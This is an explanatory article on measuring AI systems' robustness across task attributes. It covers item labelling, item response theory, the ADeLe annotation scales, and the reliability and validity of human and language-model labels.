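# Robustness across task attributes and the labelling of test items in AI evaluation

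## What does an average score hide, and what do labelled test items show?

Developers and outside evaluators usually measure how good an AI system is by running it on a benchmark, a fixed collection of questions or tasks, and reporting the share it got right. That share is an average over the benchmark's particular mixture of tasks. Robustness across task attributes is the degree to which a system's success holds up when the mixture changes, for example because the tasks get longer or less familiar. To measure it, evaluators record the properties of each task that might make it demanding and estimate how success varies with each property. Much of the method comes from psychometrics, the science of measuring human abilities with tests.

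Suppose a test has 60 short tasks and 40 long ones. System A gets 70% of each kind right. System B gets 90% of the short tasks right but only 40% of the long ones. Both score 70% overall (for B, 54 plus 16 tasks out of 100). But if four in five of the tasks people bring to these systems are long, A still gets 70% right, while B gets only 50% (a fifth of 90 plus four fifths of 40). B's accuracy on each kind of task is unchanged, but its average is lower because a smaller share of the tasks are short.

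A test designer can raise a score just as easily. In *Not a Number*, Burnell, Burden and colleagues (2022) imagine a software agent that reaches a reward in 50 of 100 navigation trials, then add 1,000 trials in which the reward lies straight ahead. If the agent passes all of these, its score rises to about 95%, though it navigates no better.

Pairs like A and B appear on real leaderboards. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, compared 1,348 language models on 5,761 questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks. Two of the models, OpenBuddy and Smaug, scored 64.97% and 64.85%, seven answers apart. OpenBuddy does better on questions about the order of adjectives, and Smaug on logical deduction with three objects. Luo and colleagues picked this pair as an illustration, and among so many models a few such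 reversals would occur by luck. Still, the totals would give almost no help to someone choosing between the two for a particular job.

### Items, attributes and labels

A test item is a question or task that is scored separately. An attribute is a property of an item that may affect success, such as its length. A label is the value recorded for that attribute on one item, such as "long" or "1,200 words". (Machine-learning researchers also use "label" to mean the correct answer to an item.) An item's labels make up its metadata. A slice is the set of items that share one or more labels. The 40 long tasks form a slice, and so would the long tasks on unfamiliar topics.

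A success curve, which psychometricians call a characteristic curve, shows how one system's probability of success varies with the value of an attribute. With only two lengths, B's curve is two points, at 90% and 40%. If the labels gave length in minutes, the curve would be a falling line, and an evaluator could read off the length at which B's chance of success drops below 50%. A system's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, is a point on this kind of curve.

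A program can count the words in an item, but an annotator (a person or, often, a language model) has to judge how much reasoning the item needs, using a written standard. Researchers call this kind of property latent. They also use "latent" for a quantity that a statistical model infers from records of right and wrong answers, such as a student's ability. An annotator can assign a judged label before any system has taken the test, and the label will be wrong if the annotator misread the item. An inferred quantity depends on who took the test, and it can shift when other systems join the sample. The 16,108 items of ADeLe, a labelled test set that appeared in *Nature* in 2026, have judged labels for how much of each ability they demand.

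### Two meanings of robustness

Of these terms, "robustness" causes the most trouble. Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, observe that machine-learning researchers either give it a narrow technical meaning or leave it undefined. They propose a definition that requires four things to be specified: the target, which should stay stable; the modifier, which changes; the domain, which is the range of changes that count; and the tolerance, which is how much the target may move. The target is robust if no change within the domain moves it by more than the tolerance.

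In AI evaluation, people choose the target and the modifier in two different ways. For some, the target is the answer to a single item and the modifier is its wording, so a robust system gives the same answer when the question is reworded. For others, the target is the success rate and the modifier is the kind of task. Systems A and B differ in this second kind of robustness. If the share of long tasks ranges from 40% to 80% and the score may move by five points, A is robust and B, which loses 20 points, is not. With a tolerance of 25 points B would pass too, so a claim of robustness means little without the range and the permitted loss. A robust system can also perform badly, since one that fails 95% of the items of every kind will score 5% whatever the mix of tasks.

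Rewording questions can change many of a model's answers while hardly changing its average score. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reworded questions from four benchmarks of facts and mathematics, checked that the meaning had stayed the same, and put them to 13 models. They switched off random sampling so that only the new wording could change an answer. Accuracy typically changed by no more than five points. For some models, though, up to 23% of the questions went from right to wrong or from wrong to right, and the changes in the two directions largely cancelled out. The models were older, including GPT-4.1 and Qwen 3, so the rates may well be lower today.

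This section covers consistent success across kinds of task, and discusses rewording only where the two overlap, as they do in a benchmark of tasks that most people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 prompts in families of four close variants. The five best systems answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try. The same five solved 85.8% of families on average when a family counted as solved only if all four runs on each of its four variants were correct.

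Every family also has a category label, and scores on the stricter measure differ greatly between categories. Gemini 4 Hydrogen solved 93.3% of the families in mathematics and algorithms and 47.9% of those in vision, while Claude Fable 5.2 solved 83.3% and 62.4%. These two current systems resemble A and B. Gemini 4 Hydrogen is, beyond reasonable doubt, much weaker on vision than on mathematics. The systems' ranking also likely reverses between the two categories, but this is less certain because the categories contain only 40 and 51 families and the systems' confidence intervals overlap in both.

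### The one-parameter logistic model

Psychometricians have a standard way of going from right and wrong answers to a statement about ability. Item response theory is a family of statistical models that estimate the abilities of test-takers and the difficulties of items together, from one table of successes and failures. The simplest member is the one-parameter logistic model, or Rasch model:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

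Ability and difficulty lie on the same scale, and a system's chance of passing an item depends only on the gap between them. A system of ability 1 has a 50% chance on an item of difficulty 1, a 73% chance on one of difficulty 0, and a 27% chance on one of difficulty 2. Ability is therefore the difficulty at which a system succeeds half the time. The items in *Representing Visual Evidence for Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) have difficulties from about −2.91 to 1.96, estimated from students' answers. A student of ability 0 would pass the easiest of them about 95% of the time and the hardest about 12%. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) fits the same formula to language models instead of students.

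The difficulty in this formula depends on both the item and the population answering it. Kelly and colleagues found that people did worst on their candidate questions in mathematics and algorithms (76% correct) and best on those in vision (84%). AI systems showed the opposite order on the questions in the final test, from 98% in mathematics down to 83% in vision. Difficulties estimated from human answers would put these categories in the wrong order for AI systems.

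A more basic limit is that the one-parameter model cannot represent B being ahead of A on one kind of item and behind on another. It assigns the same ability to any two systems that took the same items and got the same number right. If an analyst fits the model to A and B alone, with one difficulty for all short items and one for all long ones, the best fit gives both systems an 80% chance of answering a short item correctly and 55% for a long one, which is wrong for both systems. As Luo and colleagues explain, a system with higher ability has a better chance on every item under this model, and this stays true in the two-parameter version, which lets some items separate strong from weak systems more sharply than others.

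One remedy is to infer from the data which items favour which systems. Luo and colleagues place systems and items on a map and lower the predicted chance of success as the distance between a system and an item grows. The map improves the fit, but its regions have no labels, and what they turned out to represent was awkward. On a task about following directions, the items split into two clusters, 145 whose correct answer was "No" and 105 whose correct answer was "Yes". A good part of the difference between systems lay in how well they did when a particular answer was correct. Leaving this effect out of the score moved two models, only 14 correct answers apart, hundreds of places in opposite directions in the ranking.

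The other remedy is to decide in advance which attributes of an item should matter, label them, and estimate how success varies with each. An evaluator can then replace the estimated difficulty with the labelled demand and give each system a separate ability for each attribute.

### Where the approach came from

Clinical psychologists have long read test results in this way. Two people may both score 75% on a set of tests, one because of poor memory and the other because of trouble with planning and control. A psychologist who looked only at the total would miss both problems. In 2022, Burnell and colleagues applied this approach to AI evaluation with a step-by-step method for choosing informative attributes (which they call "features") of test items.

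The method starts from a benchmark with a recorded result for every item. Evaluators then list features that should affect success, which Burnell and colleagues call relevant, and features that should not, which they call irrelevant. The sorting depends on the ability being tested. The colour of a traffic light should affect how a self-driving car behaves, but the colour of an obstacle should not. Irrelevant features test robustness in the sense closer to rewording, since they should not affect success but sometimes do. Burnell and colleagues insist that the features come from theory and knowledge of the task, not from latent factors that a model extracts from a population of systems.

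They tried it on the Animal-AI Olympics, a 2019 competition in which software agents attempted tasks from research on animal cognition in a simulated arena. They took 68 agents and 99 of the simplest tasks, in which the agent only has to fetch a reward in the open. They labelled each task with the reward's size, its distance, and whether it lay in front of the agent or behind it. They also recorded two irrelevant features, the reward's colour and whether it lay to the left or the right. The labelling revealed gaps in the test, since most rewards lay between 20 and 35 units away and none between 5 and 10.

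Individually, the relevant features correlated only weakly with success, between −0.13 and −0.20. The patterns for individual agents were more informative. Burnell and colleagues drew what they call agent characteristic grids, with reward size on one axis, distance on the other, and the agent's success rate in each cell. The agent Ironbar succeeded almost everywhere on the grid. Sparklemotion and Juohmaru had similar overall success rates, but Juohmaru did well when rewards were large and close and failed elsewhere, while Sparklemotion's successes and failures followed no clear pattern. Someone choosing between the two for deployment might reasonably prefer Juohmaru, because its failures are predictable. Sparklemotion also did much better with rewards on one side than on the other, which no theory of fetching would predict.

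Averaging over the cells of a grid instead of over items gives a score that does not depend on how many items of each kind the test contains. For B, that score would be 65%, halfway between 90% and 40%, whatever the share of long tasks. In the competition data, this made little practical difference, since the cell average and the ordinary success rate had a correlation of 0.96 across the 68 agents. Burnell and colleagues expected this, because every agent had faced the same mixture of tasks. The two measures would diverge if the mixture changed.

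To test whether the labels help predict results, they set aside a quarter of the data and forecast success and failure on it. Forecasts from each agent's average were wrong 33.6% of the time. A decision tree with all the features and the agent's identity was wrong 19.7% of the time, and one with only size, distance and front-or-behind was wrong 20.6% of the time. Part of this gain seems to come from how errors were counted, because predicting yes or no from an average means guessing partly at random. Mean squared error, which measures the error in the forecast probabilities themselves, improved less, from 17.6% to 14.8% with all the features and 15.4% with three. The labels do improve prediction, but this was tested on items from the same competition.

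A year later, Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues (2023) took the argument to general scientific readers in *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI*, a policy article in *Science*. They describe a system that sorted faces into male and female with 90% accuracy. When researchers broke the result down, they found that the system had misclassified 34.5% of darker-skinned women and 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. In another case, an AI system for breast cancer screening beat six radiologists overall but missed several cancers that all six had caught.

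Burnell and colleagues recommend that evaluators report results broken down by features that might affect performance, and that benchmark designers vary those features systematically and annotate every item. They also ask researchers to publish each system's result on each item, along with the items' labels and other details, so that outsiders can run analyses nobody thought of at the time. They acknowledge that annotation takes labour, and that anyone who divides a test into enough small subsets will find alarming results in some of them by chance. They therefore advise naming the important features beforehand and correcting for the number of comparisons.

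Labelling test items has become more common than publishing results for each item. In *Measuring what Matters*, a review of language-model benchmarks, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) recorded some description of item metadata, such as topic or difficulty level, in 322 entries and none in 126. Item-by-item results were rarely published at first. The *Science* article cites a finding that only 4% of papers at top AI venues reported their evaluation results in full. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that item-level data are still rarely shared, and presents OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 items.

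Published test items can leak into the training data of later systems and spoil the test. The paper responds that developers can only filter out test items they know about, and that evaluators can hold some items back or release them after a delay. Kelly and colleagues made 112 of their 544 prompts public and kept the other 432 private.

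## How do test items get their labels, and where are the labels kept?

Evaluators obtain labels in four ways: choosing an attribute when they generate the item, computing it from the text or from past results, asking people to rate it, and having a language model rate it against a written standard. The labels that are easiest to obtain mostly describe an item's surface features. Labels that help explain a failure usually require judgement, which takes more work and is easier to get wrong.

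### Choosing attributes when generating items

When a program writes the test items, its settings can serve as labels. A generator of arithmetic exercises might take the number of additions as a setting and store that number with each exercise. Once someone has written the program, labelling takes almost no work. The label is set before the item is written, so nobody can mislabel an item by misreading it.

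A setting can still be a poor guide to what makes an item demanding. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026), the *Nature* paper on ADeLe, describes an exercise of ten simple additions that counts as correct only if all ten answers are right. A system that gets 95% of single additions right would pass about 60% of these exercises if its errors are independent, even though the exercise requires no more skill with numbers than one addition. An evaluator who had labelled the exercise as harder arithmetic would wrongly attribute the lower pass rate to limited reasoning, when it comes from accumulated slips.

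Zhou and colleagues decided against calibrating their scales with generated items, such as reasoning problems with added steps. Each generator would have produced its own scale, with no way to compare an extra step in one kind of puzzle with an extra step in another. Generated items are very useful for varying one attribute while holding the others constant, but they don't help with the many existing benchmarks whose questions people wrote by hand.

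### Computing attributes from text and results

A program can label existing items in seconds if the attribute can be computed from their text. Educators have long used readability formulas to match texts to readers. The Flesch score, for instance, depends on sentence length and syllables per word. Other formulas measure how often a text repeats words.

In *Benchmark Transparency* (2024), Kovatchev and Lease described test items by six computed dimensions: ambiguity, difficulty, discriminability (how well an item separates strong systems from weak ones), length, noise and perplexity (how unexpected the wording is to a language model). They changed the mixture of items along each dimension in a reading-comprehension test and a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Across 135 models, this often affected the results more than changing the scoring metric did.

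Some of the six dimensions explain a system's failures better than others. Measuring length requires only the text, and measuring perplexity also requires a language model. Analysts normally infer difficulty and discriminability from many systems' results, so these two explain little. For example, finding that a system fails on difficult items shows only that it fails where other systems fail.

### Ratings by people

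People can label attributes that no formula captures. An early large example is ImageNet-X, which Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues published in 2022. It builds on ImageNet, a benchmark in which a system must name the object in a photograph. Annotators labelled all 50,000 validation images and 12,000 training images for 16 factors of variation, such as pose, background, brightness, size and whether something blocks the view. They saw each image next to three typical images of the same class and picked the factors that set it apart. A photograph of a dog from behind might get the label "pose".

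Idrissi and colleagues then examined the mistakes of 2,200 image classifiers, which tended to fail on the same factors whatever their architecture and training method. Data augmentation, or training on altered copies of images, improved performance on some factors and made it worse on others. For example, strong random cropping made classifiers worse at recognising small objects, which average accuracy does not show.

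The typical images gave the annotators something definite to compare with, but they also made the labels relative. "Smaller" means smaller than in those three images, so the same photograph could get a different label if the annotators compared it with other images.

The main obstacle to human rating is time. Zhou and colleagues had five people, all co-authors, rate a sample of ADeLe's items, and rating 50 items on a single scale usually took 30 to 60 minutes. At that pace, one person would need roughly 2,900 to 5,800 hours to rate all 16,108 items once on all 18 scales. Human rating is more practical for small sets, such as the software tasks that METR, an evaluation group, rates for messiness.

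Human raters also make mistakes. The five raters met to settle their disagreements and traced them to misread terms, questions beyond a rater's expertise, and cultural differences over what counts as common knowledge. They could not explain some of their ratings in hindsight, and Zhou and colleagues suspect fatigue.

### Ratings by a language model

A language model can apply the same labelling instructions to thousands of items. In *Language Task Difficulty Prediction Through LLM-Annotated Meta-Features*, Moros-Daval, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2024) tried this with OpenAI's GPT-4 on about 25,000 items from 13 tasks. They chose 11 features: uncertainty, negation, time, space, vocabulary, modality (claims about what is necessary or possible), theory of mind, reasoning, compositionality, anaphora (words such as pronouns that refer back) and noise (typing errors). For each feature,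 they gave the model a definition, a scale and a few rated examples. A question about the moves open to a chess player whose knight is under attack might get 2 for reasoning and 0.2 for vocabulary, while one asking for the definition of "sesquipedalian" might get 0 for reasoning and 0.7 for vocabulary.

The researchers split each item into sentences and answer choices, had GPT-4 rate the pieces, and averaged the ratings, which took more than 933,000 labels. A drawback of averaging is that one hard sentence in a long, easy passage hardly changes the label. Vocabulary was rated from 0 to 1 and uncertainty from 0 to 10, while reasoning had no upper limit, so scores weren't comparable across features. When GPT-4 gave a number outside a scale, they changed it to the nearest permitted value.

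Moros-Daval and colleagues tested whether these labels were worth the expense by comparing them with readability formulas and similar word statistics. They defined an item's difficulty as the share of models that got it wrong, fitted their predictors to three quarters of the items, and predicted the difficulty of the rest. They scored the predictions with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and about 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average difficulty. The language model's labels predicted difficulty better on eight tasks, the formulas and word statistics did better on four, and the two tied on one.

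The gap was largest on a task about what follows from statements such as "Charles remembers that Amelia believes…". The labels scored 0.90 on it and the readability formulas −0.03. Readability formulas don't measure who believes what. On questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, both scored −0.07, so neither captured what made the items hard.

Both methods scored between 0.68 and 0.85 on four subjects from MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, but these figures are probably too high. MMLU has only about 100 test questions in each of the four subjects, while Moros-Daval and colleagues report over a thousand instances per task. Altered copies of the same question therefore very likely ended up on both sides of the split, and a predictor trained on one copy of a question would do well on another with almost any set of features.

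### The ADeLe scales

ADeLe, whose authors include all three from the 2024 work, replaced the mixed scales with 18 scales that all run from 0 to 5. Every item gets a whole number on each scale. Zero means the item makes no demand of that kind, and the top level, written 5+, covers everything from 5 upwards. Eleven scales describe what Zhou and colleagues call "elemental" cognitive abilities, five describe knowledge, and two describe "extraneous" features that make an item harder without requiring more of any ability.

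| Group | Scale | What the item demands, or what the scale records |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | Attention and scan | Finding particular elements in a body of information |
| Cognitive | Verbal comprehension | Understanding texts and stories |
| Cognitive | Verbal expression | Putting ideas into words |
| Cognitive | Conceptualisation, learning and abstraction | Forming new concepts, drawing analogies, generalising from examples |
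| Cognitive | Identifying relevant information | Telling what helps with the task from what does not |
| Cognitive | Critical thinking processes | Monitoring and steering several lines of thought |
| Cognitive | Calibrating knowns and unknowns | Recognising the limits of one's own knowledge |
| Cognitive | Mind modelling and social cognition | Reasoning about other people's beliefs, intentions and emotions |
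| Cognitive | Logical reasoning | Applying rules to premises |
| Cognitive | Quantitative reasoning | Working with numbers and quantities |
| Cognitive | Spatio-physical reasoning | Understanding spatial relations and physical interactions |
| Knowledge | Applied sciences | Medicine, law, business, engineering and similar fields |
| Knowledge | Everyday knowledge | What most people in a society pick up from daily life |
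| Knowledge | Formal sciences | Mathematics, logic, statistics, computer science |
| Knowledge | Natural sciences | Physics, chemistry, biology and similar fields |
| Knowledge | Social sciences and humanities | History, psychology, literature and similar fields |
| Extraneous | Atypicality | How unlikely it is that the item has appeared online, in textbooks or in tests |
| Extraneous | Volume | The time a competent person would need, on a logarithmic scale |

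The catalogue grew out of an earlier list of 14 abilities that researchers had drawn from human psychology, animal cognition and AI. Zhou and colleagues kept the seven that apply to language models and divided some of them further. They treated two abilities as separate if many conceivable tasks would need a lot of one and little of the other, even if the two usually go together in people or in current AI systems. They did not want the catalogue to depend on which systems existed at the time. For example, reasoning scales might have provided little information about the models of 2024, but became informative when models trained to reason at length arrived.

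Each scale has its own rubric, a written standard that defines the ability, describes each level and gives three example items for each level. Six levels on 18 scales make 324 examples. The annotator was GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model. Zhou and colleagues print the prompt in the paper's supplement. It contains one rubric, one item and an instruction to reason step by step before giving a number. Labelling the whole set took 289,944 ratings, 18 for every item. GPT-4o's ratings agreed well with the human raters' consensus, though how much that agreement proves is a separate question.

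The two extraneous scales are meant to catch confusions like the one about ten additions. That exercise gets a higher volume label, but its level for quantitative reasoning does not change. Atypicality covers the opposite error, in which a system looks more able than it is because its training data included the question or one much like it. The atypicality label is necessarily a guess, because GPT-4o was given only the rubric and the item and could not look up what any system's training data contained.

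A nineteenth number, unguessability, gives the chance that a guess will be wrong, on a scale from 0 to 100. According to *ADeLe v1.0*, the project's website from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a program computes it from the number of answer choices. A question with four options gets 75, and a good open question gets 100. A question with three absurd options and one sensible one also gets 75, because only the number of choices counts.

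An item's 19 numbers together form its profile. For a typical problem from GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems, Zhou and colleagues give 2 for quantitative reasoning, 1 for logical reasoning, 0 for conceptualisation and low values on the other scales. Two items can have nearly opposite profiles. In the Sally–Anne task, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away, and the question is where Sally will look. Zhou and colleagues suggest level 4 for mind modelling and 0 for quantitative reasoning. For a puzzle that starts "if all A are B, some B are C" and asks how A relates to a further group, E, they suggest 4 for logical reasoning and 0 for mind modelling.

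### The items and how they were chosen

Zhou and colleagues took the items from 20 benchmarks, most of which came from papers at six AI conferences in 2024. They wanted questions with an objective answer that a program could check and, for multiple choice, at least four options. They also meant to leave out benchmarks on which models such as GPT-4 scored above 75%. GPT-4o scores above 95% on five of the 20, including questions from the SAT, the American college admission test, so they appear to have applied this rule to whole collections.

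They drew up to 500 items from each of 63 tasks, 21,996 in all, and then discarded more than a quarter, mostly through two filters. The first removed any item that GPT-4o gave the lowest rating for the accuracy of its answer key, its objectivity or its clarity. The second removed about 12% of the remaining items because GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not clearly agree about whether an answer was correct.

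The first filter was rough, as a person who checked 50 items that GPT-4o had marked down for a wrong answer key agreed with 32% of its judgements, disagreed with 6% and could not tell for 62%. The final set of 16,108 items is therefore weighted towards questions that are easy for language models to grade. About a third of the items come from one benchmark, MMLU-Pro, which has multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects.

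### What the labels showed about the 20 benchmarks

Because every item was rated on the same scales, Zhou and colleagues could compare the abilities a benchmark requires with those its designers say it measures. They call a benchmark sensitive if, for each ability its designers say it measures, its items average at least level 2 on that ability's scale and cover a range of levels (a standard deviation of at least 1). They call it specific if its items average below level 2 on every scale the designers do not mention.

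None of the 20 benchmarks did well on both. Only five were sensitive to any of the abilities their designers named: ChemLLMBench, MMLU-Pro, SciBench, OmniMath and the mathematics part of LiveBench. Six were not sensitive to any ability on the list.

Civil Service Examination, a set of questions from Chinese recruitment tests, is presented by its designers as a test of logical reasoning, but its labels for logical reasoning do not pass the threshold. Its questions vary widely in the knowledge they require of applied sciences (an average of 2.1) and social sciences (2.0). A system could fail many of them for lack of knowledge rather than poor reasoning. TempReason and TimeQA test reasoning about time, but everyday knowledge is the only demand that passes the threshold in either.

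In MedCalcBench, models perform medical calculations using patient notes. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the benchmark really tests whether a model can find the right information in the notes. This conclusion is stronger than the data support, because the benchmark counts as sensitive only on the attention and scan scale, where its average is 2.0, exactly at the threshold.

The thresholds are a reasonable way to find benchmarks to look at more closely, but missing one is not enough to show that a benchmark "lacks validity". If every item in a test demanded level 4 logical reasoning, the test would fail the first condition for lack of variation. It might still separate strong systems from weak ones very well, though it could not show at which level a system begins to fail. The second condition is hard to meet because almost any written question takes some comprehension.

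The profiles are more convincing where they explain scores that seem contradictory. Zhou and colleagues tested a small reasoning model from early 2025, DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B, on four benchmarks that supposedly measure reasoning. It scored 90.5% on GSM8K, 61.8% on the easy part of OlymMATH (a set of olympiad problems), 59.1% on the science questions of GPQA and 13.3% on the hard part of OlymMATH. Someone could argue that the model reasons well or badly, depending on which score they cite.

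The easy and hard parts of OlymMATH have similar labels, except that the hard part demands more quantitative reasoning, logical reasoning and conceptualisation. GPQA demands less reasoning than even the easy part, but much more knowledge of natural and applied sciences. So the model's low score on the hard olympiad problems and its middling score on GPQA probably have different causes, and more training in reasoning would help less on GPQA.

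ADeLe also has gaps. In the 2025 preprint, Zhou and colleagues report that most of the benchmarks have level 0 for mind modelling and spatio-physical reasoning. ADeLe also has very few good items at level 5 or above, so items are scarcest in the range of most interest for the strong systems of late 2026.

### Do the levels correspond to anything outside the rubric?

To make levels comparable across the 18 scales, so that level 4 in logic matches level 4 in chemistry, Zhou and colleagues based them on the share of people who could answer a question. They began with knowledge, where levels 1 to 5 correspond roughly to primary school, middle school, high school, undergraduate and graduate education. Using international figures on how many people reach each stage, and allowing for the fact that people specialise as they go on, they estimated that about one person in 10^(level − 1) could answer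 a question of a given level. The scale is therefore logarithmic, like the one for earthquake magnitudes, with about one person in 10 able to answer a level 2 question and one in 10,000 a level 5 question.

They also define the levels more formally. An item belongs to level L if at least 95% of random groups of 10^L people would include someone who answers it correctly. They specify the highest such L, but it has to be the lowest, since a larger group is more likely to include someone who knows the answer. If a share p of people can answer, the chance that a group of n includes at least one of them is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For this to reach 95%, p must be at least 26% with 10 people, 3% with 100 and 0.3% with 1,000. Level 3 therefore covers questions that between 0.3% and 3% of people can answer, which fits the rule of one in 100.

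This definition doesn't work for multiple-choice questions as they are presented. With ten options, a tenth of people would be right by guessing, which puts the item at level 2 or lower, however obscure its subject. Yet both GPT-4o and the human raters placed a ten-option question in the supplement, about manual treatment for a cancer patient with back pain, at level 5 for applied knowledge. The definition makes sense only if the question is imagined without its options and guessing is counted only in the separate score.

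The Sally–Anne task is a worse fit. Zhou and colleagues say it "may be" level 4, which would mean that about one person in 1,000 can solve it, but most children pass it by the age of five. The example suggests that the rubric for mind modelling ranks items by how elaborate the reasoning looks rather than by how many people can do it.

Outside the knowledge scales, the link to population shares was a rule of thumb, and Zhou and colleagues left a proper calibration to future work. This would need answers from broad samples of people, and very large samples at the upper levels, because a question that one person in 10,000 can answer would on average get one correct answer from 10,000 participants. Even a perfect calibration would describe what is hard for people, and the results of *Humanity's First Exam* show that the order of difficulty can be different for AI systems. Until someone has done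 the calibration, comparing levels within a scale is safer than comparing them between scales.

### Where the labels are kept

According to the *Dataset Card for ADeLe*, ADeLe stores each item in the same file as its labels, which include its levels on the 18 scales and its unguessability score. Anyone can get access after sharing contact details and agreeing not to post examples online. The ban on posting is meant to keep the items out of training data, but it can only limit new copies, because Zhou and colleagues chose benchmarks that were already public.

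The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence asks people who run ADeLe on a new system to send back each item's identifier, the prompt, the response and whether the response was correct. The identifier links each result to the item's labels, so an analyst can look up the labels of every item a system failed, and nobody has to label the items again for the next system.

Labels can be connected in the same way to larger collections of results, such as the OpenEval archive or records in Every Eval Ever, a shared format for reporting evaluations. An analyst could label a benchmark once and attach the labels to existing results, provided that the labels and results use the same identifiers and the same version of each question. If the benchmark's maintainers corrected or reworded an item between the evaluation and the labelling, the label may describe a question that the system was never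 given.

Each label also needs a record of the rubric version and the annotator that produced it. A results file that lists only "4 for logical reasoning" is incomplete, because the rubric and the annotator can both change. ADeLe's labels come from version 1.0 of the rubrics and one particular release of GPT-4o. Zhou and colleagues expect to add scales and higher levels. When they repeated the labelling with two other language models, the smaller one, Llama-3.1-8B, matched the human consensus less closely.

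## How far can the labels be trusted?

A label is unreliable if a second annotator, or the same annotator on another day, would give the item a different value. Even a label that every annotator agrees on can be invalid, meaning that it does not reflect the attribute it is supposed to measure.

Reliability is easier to check than validity, because a second set of ratings is enough. Checking validity requires data other than ratings, such as the share of people who can answer an item, and nobody has collected such data for most of ADeLe's scales.

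### ADeLe's rater study

Zhou and colleagues drew 50 items for each of the 18 scales, 900 in all, with at least three items at every level so that rare levels would be represented. Three of the five human raters scored each item, at first working alone. If their highest and lowest ratings were two or more levels apart, they discussed the item until they agreed. Otherwise the item got the majority rating, which always exists because three ratings within two neighbouring levels cannot tie. This is a version of the Delphi method, a structured way of bringing a group of judges to a consensus.

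They measured agreement with an index called r_WG:

r_WG = 1 − (variance of the ratings an item received / variance expected from random ratings)

With six levels, random ratings have a variance of (6² − 1)/12, or about 2.92. Identical ratings score 1, and ratings as scattered as random ones score 0. Researchers generally accept scores above 0.7. The last column of the table comes from a separate check in which GPT-4o relabelled 200 multiple-choice questions after their answer options were reordered.

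| Scale | Human raters, before discussion | Human consensus and GPT-4o | GPT-4o and itself, options reordered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention and scan | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Verbal comprehension | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Verbal expression | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Conceptualisation, learning and abstraction | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Identifying relevant information | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Critical thinking processes | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
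| Calibrating knowns and unknowns | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Mind modelling and social cognition | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Logical reasoning | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Quantitative reasoning | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Spatio-physical reasoning | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Applied sciences | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| Everyday knowledge | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| Formal sciences | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Natural sciences | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
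| Social sciences and humanities | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Atypicality | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| Volume | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| Average | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.92 |

(The 2025 preprint calls the figures for GPT-4o and the consensus Spearman correlations, which would show only that the two rank items alike. The *Nature* version gives them as r_WG.)

These numbers are good, but two raters who were exactly one level apart on every item would still score 0.83. An average of 0.86 therefore shows that GPT-4o is seldom far from the level people pick, but not that it usually picks the same one, and a difference of one level is large on a logarithmic scale.

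Easy agreement also raises the index. The consensus and GPT-4o both gave level 0 to 27 of the 50 items for mind modelling, and to 29 for spatio-physical reasoning. It is easy to see that an algebra problem requires no theory of other minds. Agreement on such items is weak evidence that the annotators can tell level 3 from level 4, which is where an evaluator would look for the point at which a system starts to fail.

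Some of the large disagreements are about whether an attribute applies at all. People rated a question on the results of fertilisation at level 0 for applied sciences, presumably because they counted it as natural science, while GPT-4o rated it at level 4. Zhou and colleagues state that they found no case among the 900 in which the human consensus was two or more levels above GPT-4o's label, but their grid of ratings for everyday knowledge seems to contain two, which people rated at level 3 and GPT-4o at 0 or 1. GPT-4o's labels for everyday knowledge were also the least consistent of any scale when the options were reordered.

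The choice of annotator matters too. DeepSeek-V3, a model with downloadable weights, averaged 0.83 agreement with the human consensus, and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B averaged 0.74. Both did worst on formal sciences, at 0.67 and 0.54. The human raters were co-authors, and the team had revised the rubrics over several rounds of trials with human and AI annotators, so people new to the scales might well agree less.

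### Agreement on the wrong value

One of ADeLe's own items shows that agreement between annotators does not prove a label is right. It describes a celebrity who is the subject of gossip. If she says nothing, the public will believe the rumours, and if she denies them, they will spread faster. The question is which of four statements must then be true. The human consensus and GPT-4o both put the item at level 5 for mind modelling, which implies that only about one person in 10,000 could answer it, and that is very hard to believe. GPT-4o answered correctly, and Zhou and colleagues concede that both annotators may be wrong in cases like this.

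Studies from 2026 in other fields find the same problem on a larger scale. *Reproducibility is not construct validity* (Batzdorfer and Santagiustina, 2026) used submissions to the European Commission's consultation on regulating AI. For 348 of them, the respondent had also answered survey questions, on a scale from 0 to 5, about their concern for safety, their concern for rights and the importance of explainability. A language model, Qwen3.5, rated each text five times for the same three things on the same scale. Its five sets of ratings were almost identical, with intraclass correlations of 0.994 to 0.996, where 1 is perfect agreement. But their correlation with the survey answers was 0.176 for rights, 0.097 for explainability and 0.029 for safety.

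The survey is also an imperfect standard for judging the labels. A business association's public writing about risk may differ from its survey answers, and Batzdorfer and Santagiustina found that such associations expressed more concern in their texts than in the survey. The labels may therefore be a fair measure of public rhetoric, but they are useless for measuring what the same people report in a survey, and the agreement between five runs did not reveal this. Repeating a run is the weakest test of an annotator, particularly when random sampling is switched off, as it was for ADeLe's model.

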